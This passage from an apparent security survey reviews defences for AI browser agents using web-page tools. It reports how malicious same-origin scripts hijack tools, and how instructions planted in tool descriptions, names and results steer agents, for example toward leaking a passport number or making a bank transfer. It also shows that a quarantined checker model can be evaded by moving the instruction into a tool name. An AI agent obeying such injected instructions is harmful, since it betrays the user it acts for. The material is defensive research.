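Lee and colleagues consider a page whose advertising or visitor-counting script has become malicious. The script shares the site's origin, so it can remove the site's tools, replace them or claim a useful tool name before the site does. In their design, the browser gives a script an unforgeable handle when it registers a tool, and only a script with that handle can change or remove the tool. Attempts to replace or remove another script's tool succeeded in all 20 trials without handles and in none with them.

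The handle shows that the same party still controls a tool, but not who that party is. The hostile script gets valid handles for its own tools, just as the airline does. It could register `confirm_passenger_details`, and the agent might send it the user's passport number. Labels based on the handles therefore gave no protection against hostile instructions in a tool's description. Those instructions worked in 69 of 80 runs without any defence and in 71 of 80 with the labels.

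Lee and colleagues then added a quarantined model that reads tool descriptions and results before the main agent does. Successful attacks through descriptions fell to 0 of 80, and those through results fell from 42 to 2. Agents completed 56 of 80 tasks under attack, compared with 61 of 80 without an attack, a difference that could be due to chance. But an attacker who knew the quarantined model's instructions and could see which attempts worked got 15 of 16 attacks past it, typically after one rewrite, by moving the hostile message into the tool's name. Lee and colleagues suggest blocking calls until the quarantined model has checked everything the agent can see about a tool, including its name.

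Removing a tool also doesn't remove its earlier results from the agent's conversation. In one test, a tool's result contained an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Clearing the old page's tools reduced the attack success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the instruction remained. The rate fell to zero when the system also treated the leftover text as untrusted.

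Lee and colleagues conclude that browsers would have to record which script registered each tool and that sites would have to declare which scripts they trust. INTACT already keeps such records for page elements. The prototype imitates browser features in ordinary JavaScript, and no browser yet provides the protection.

### The candidate units compared

The table compares these units with the origins and labels that other designs use. The effects it lists for open-ended tasks are inferred from how each design works, because nobody has tested all of the designs on the same tasks.

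| Unit | Who assigns it | Can a model influence it? | Effect of open-ended tasks | What still passes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of a script | The browser, from the page's address | No | Pages need other servers' consent | Forged requests, and anything inside one origin |
| List of origins for an agent (Agent Origin Sets) | A gating model, and the browser enforces the list | Yes, though the gate reads no page text | The list grows | Unwanted flows between listed sites, and misuse of writable ones |
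| Origin labels on data (SOPGuard) | The agent's own model | Yes | More prompts | Harmful clicks, and leaks inside one origin |
| Labels from site operators (SPIDES) | Operators, for sites the user has listed | No | More approvals once the agent reads untrusted text | Text with wrong or missing labels |
| Labels inferred from page structure (Prismata) | A model that labels containers before their contents | Yes | More controls stay active | Elements that the model labels wrongly |
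| Record of which script made an element (INTACT) | Software that watches scripts as the page loads | No | Comparing elements fails | Strangers' text that the site's own server sends |
| Delegated token (OAuth) | The service defines scopes, and the user approves them | Not the scope, but the model chooses how to use it | Users grant broader scopes | Any use within the scope, for any purpose |
| Task policy (CELLMATE) | A model, from the user's request, and the user confirms | Yes, though the model reads no page text | Vague requests get no access | Hostile contents in allowed requests |
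| Task template (Agent Access Model) | A person, before the run | No | New kinds of task have no template | Leaks through approved outputs |
| Tool server (MCP) | The authorization server, from the tool server's address | Not the binding, but the model chooses the calls | More servers and accumulating scopes | One server's text steering calls to another |
| Tool on a page (WebMCP-Phalanx) | The browser, when a script registers the tool | No | More sites and scripts can offer tools | Hostile tools from scripts on the site's own pages |
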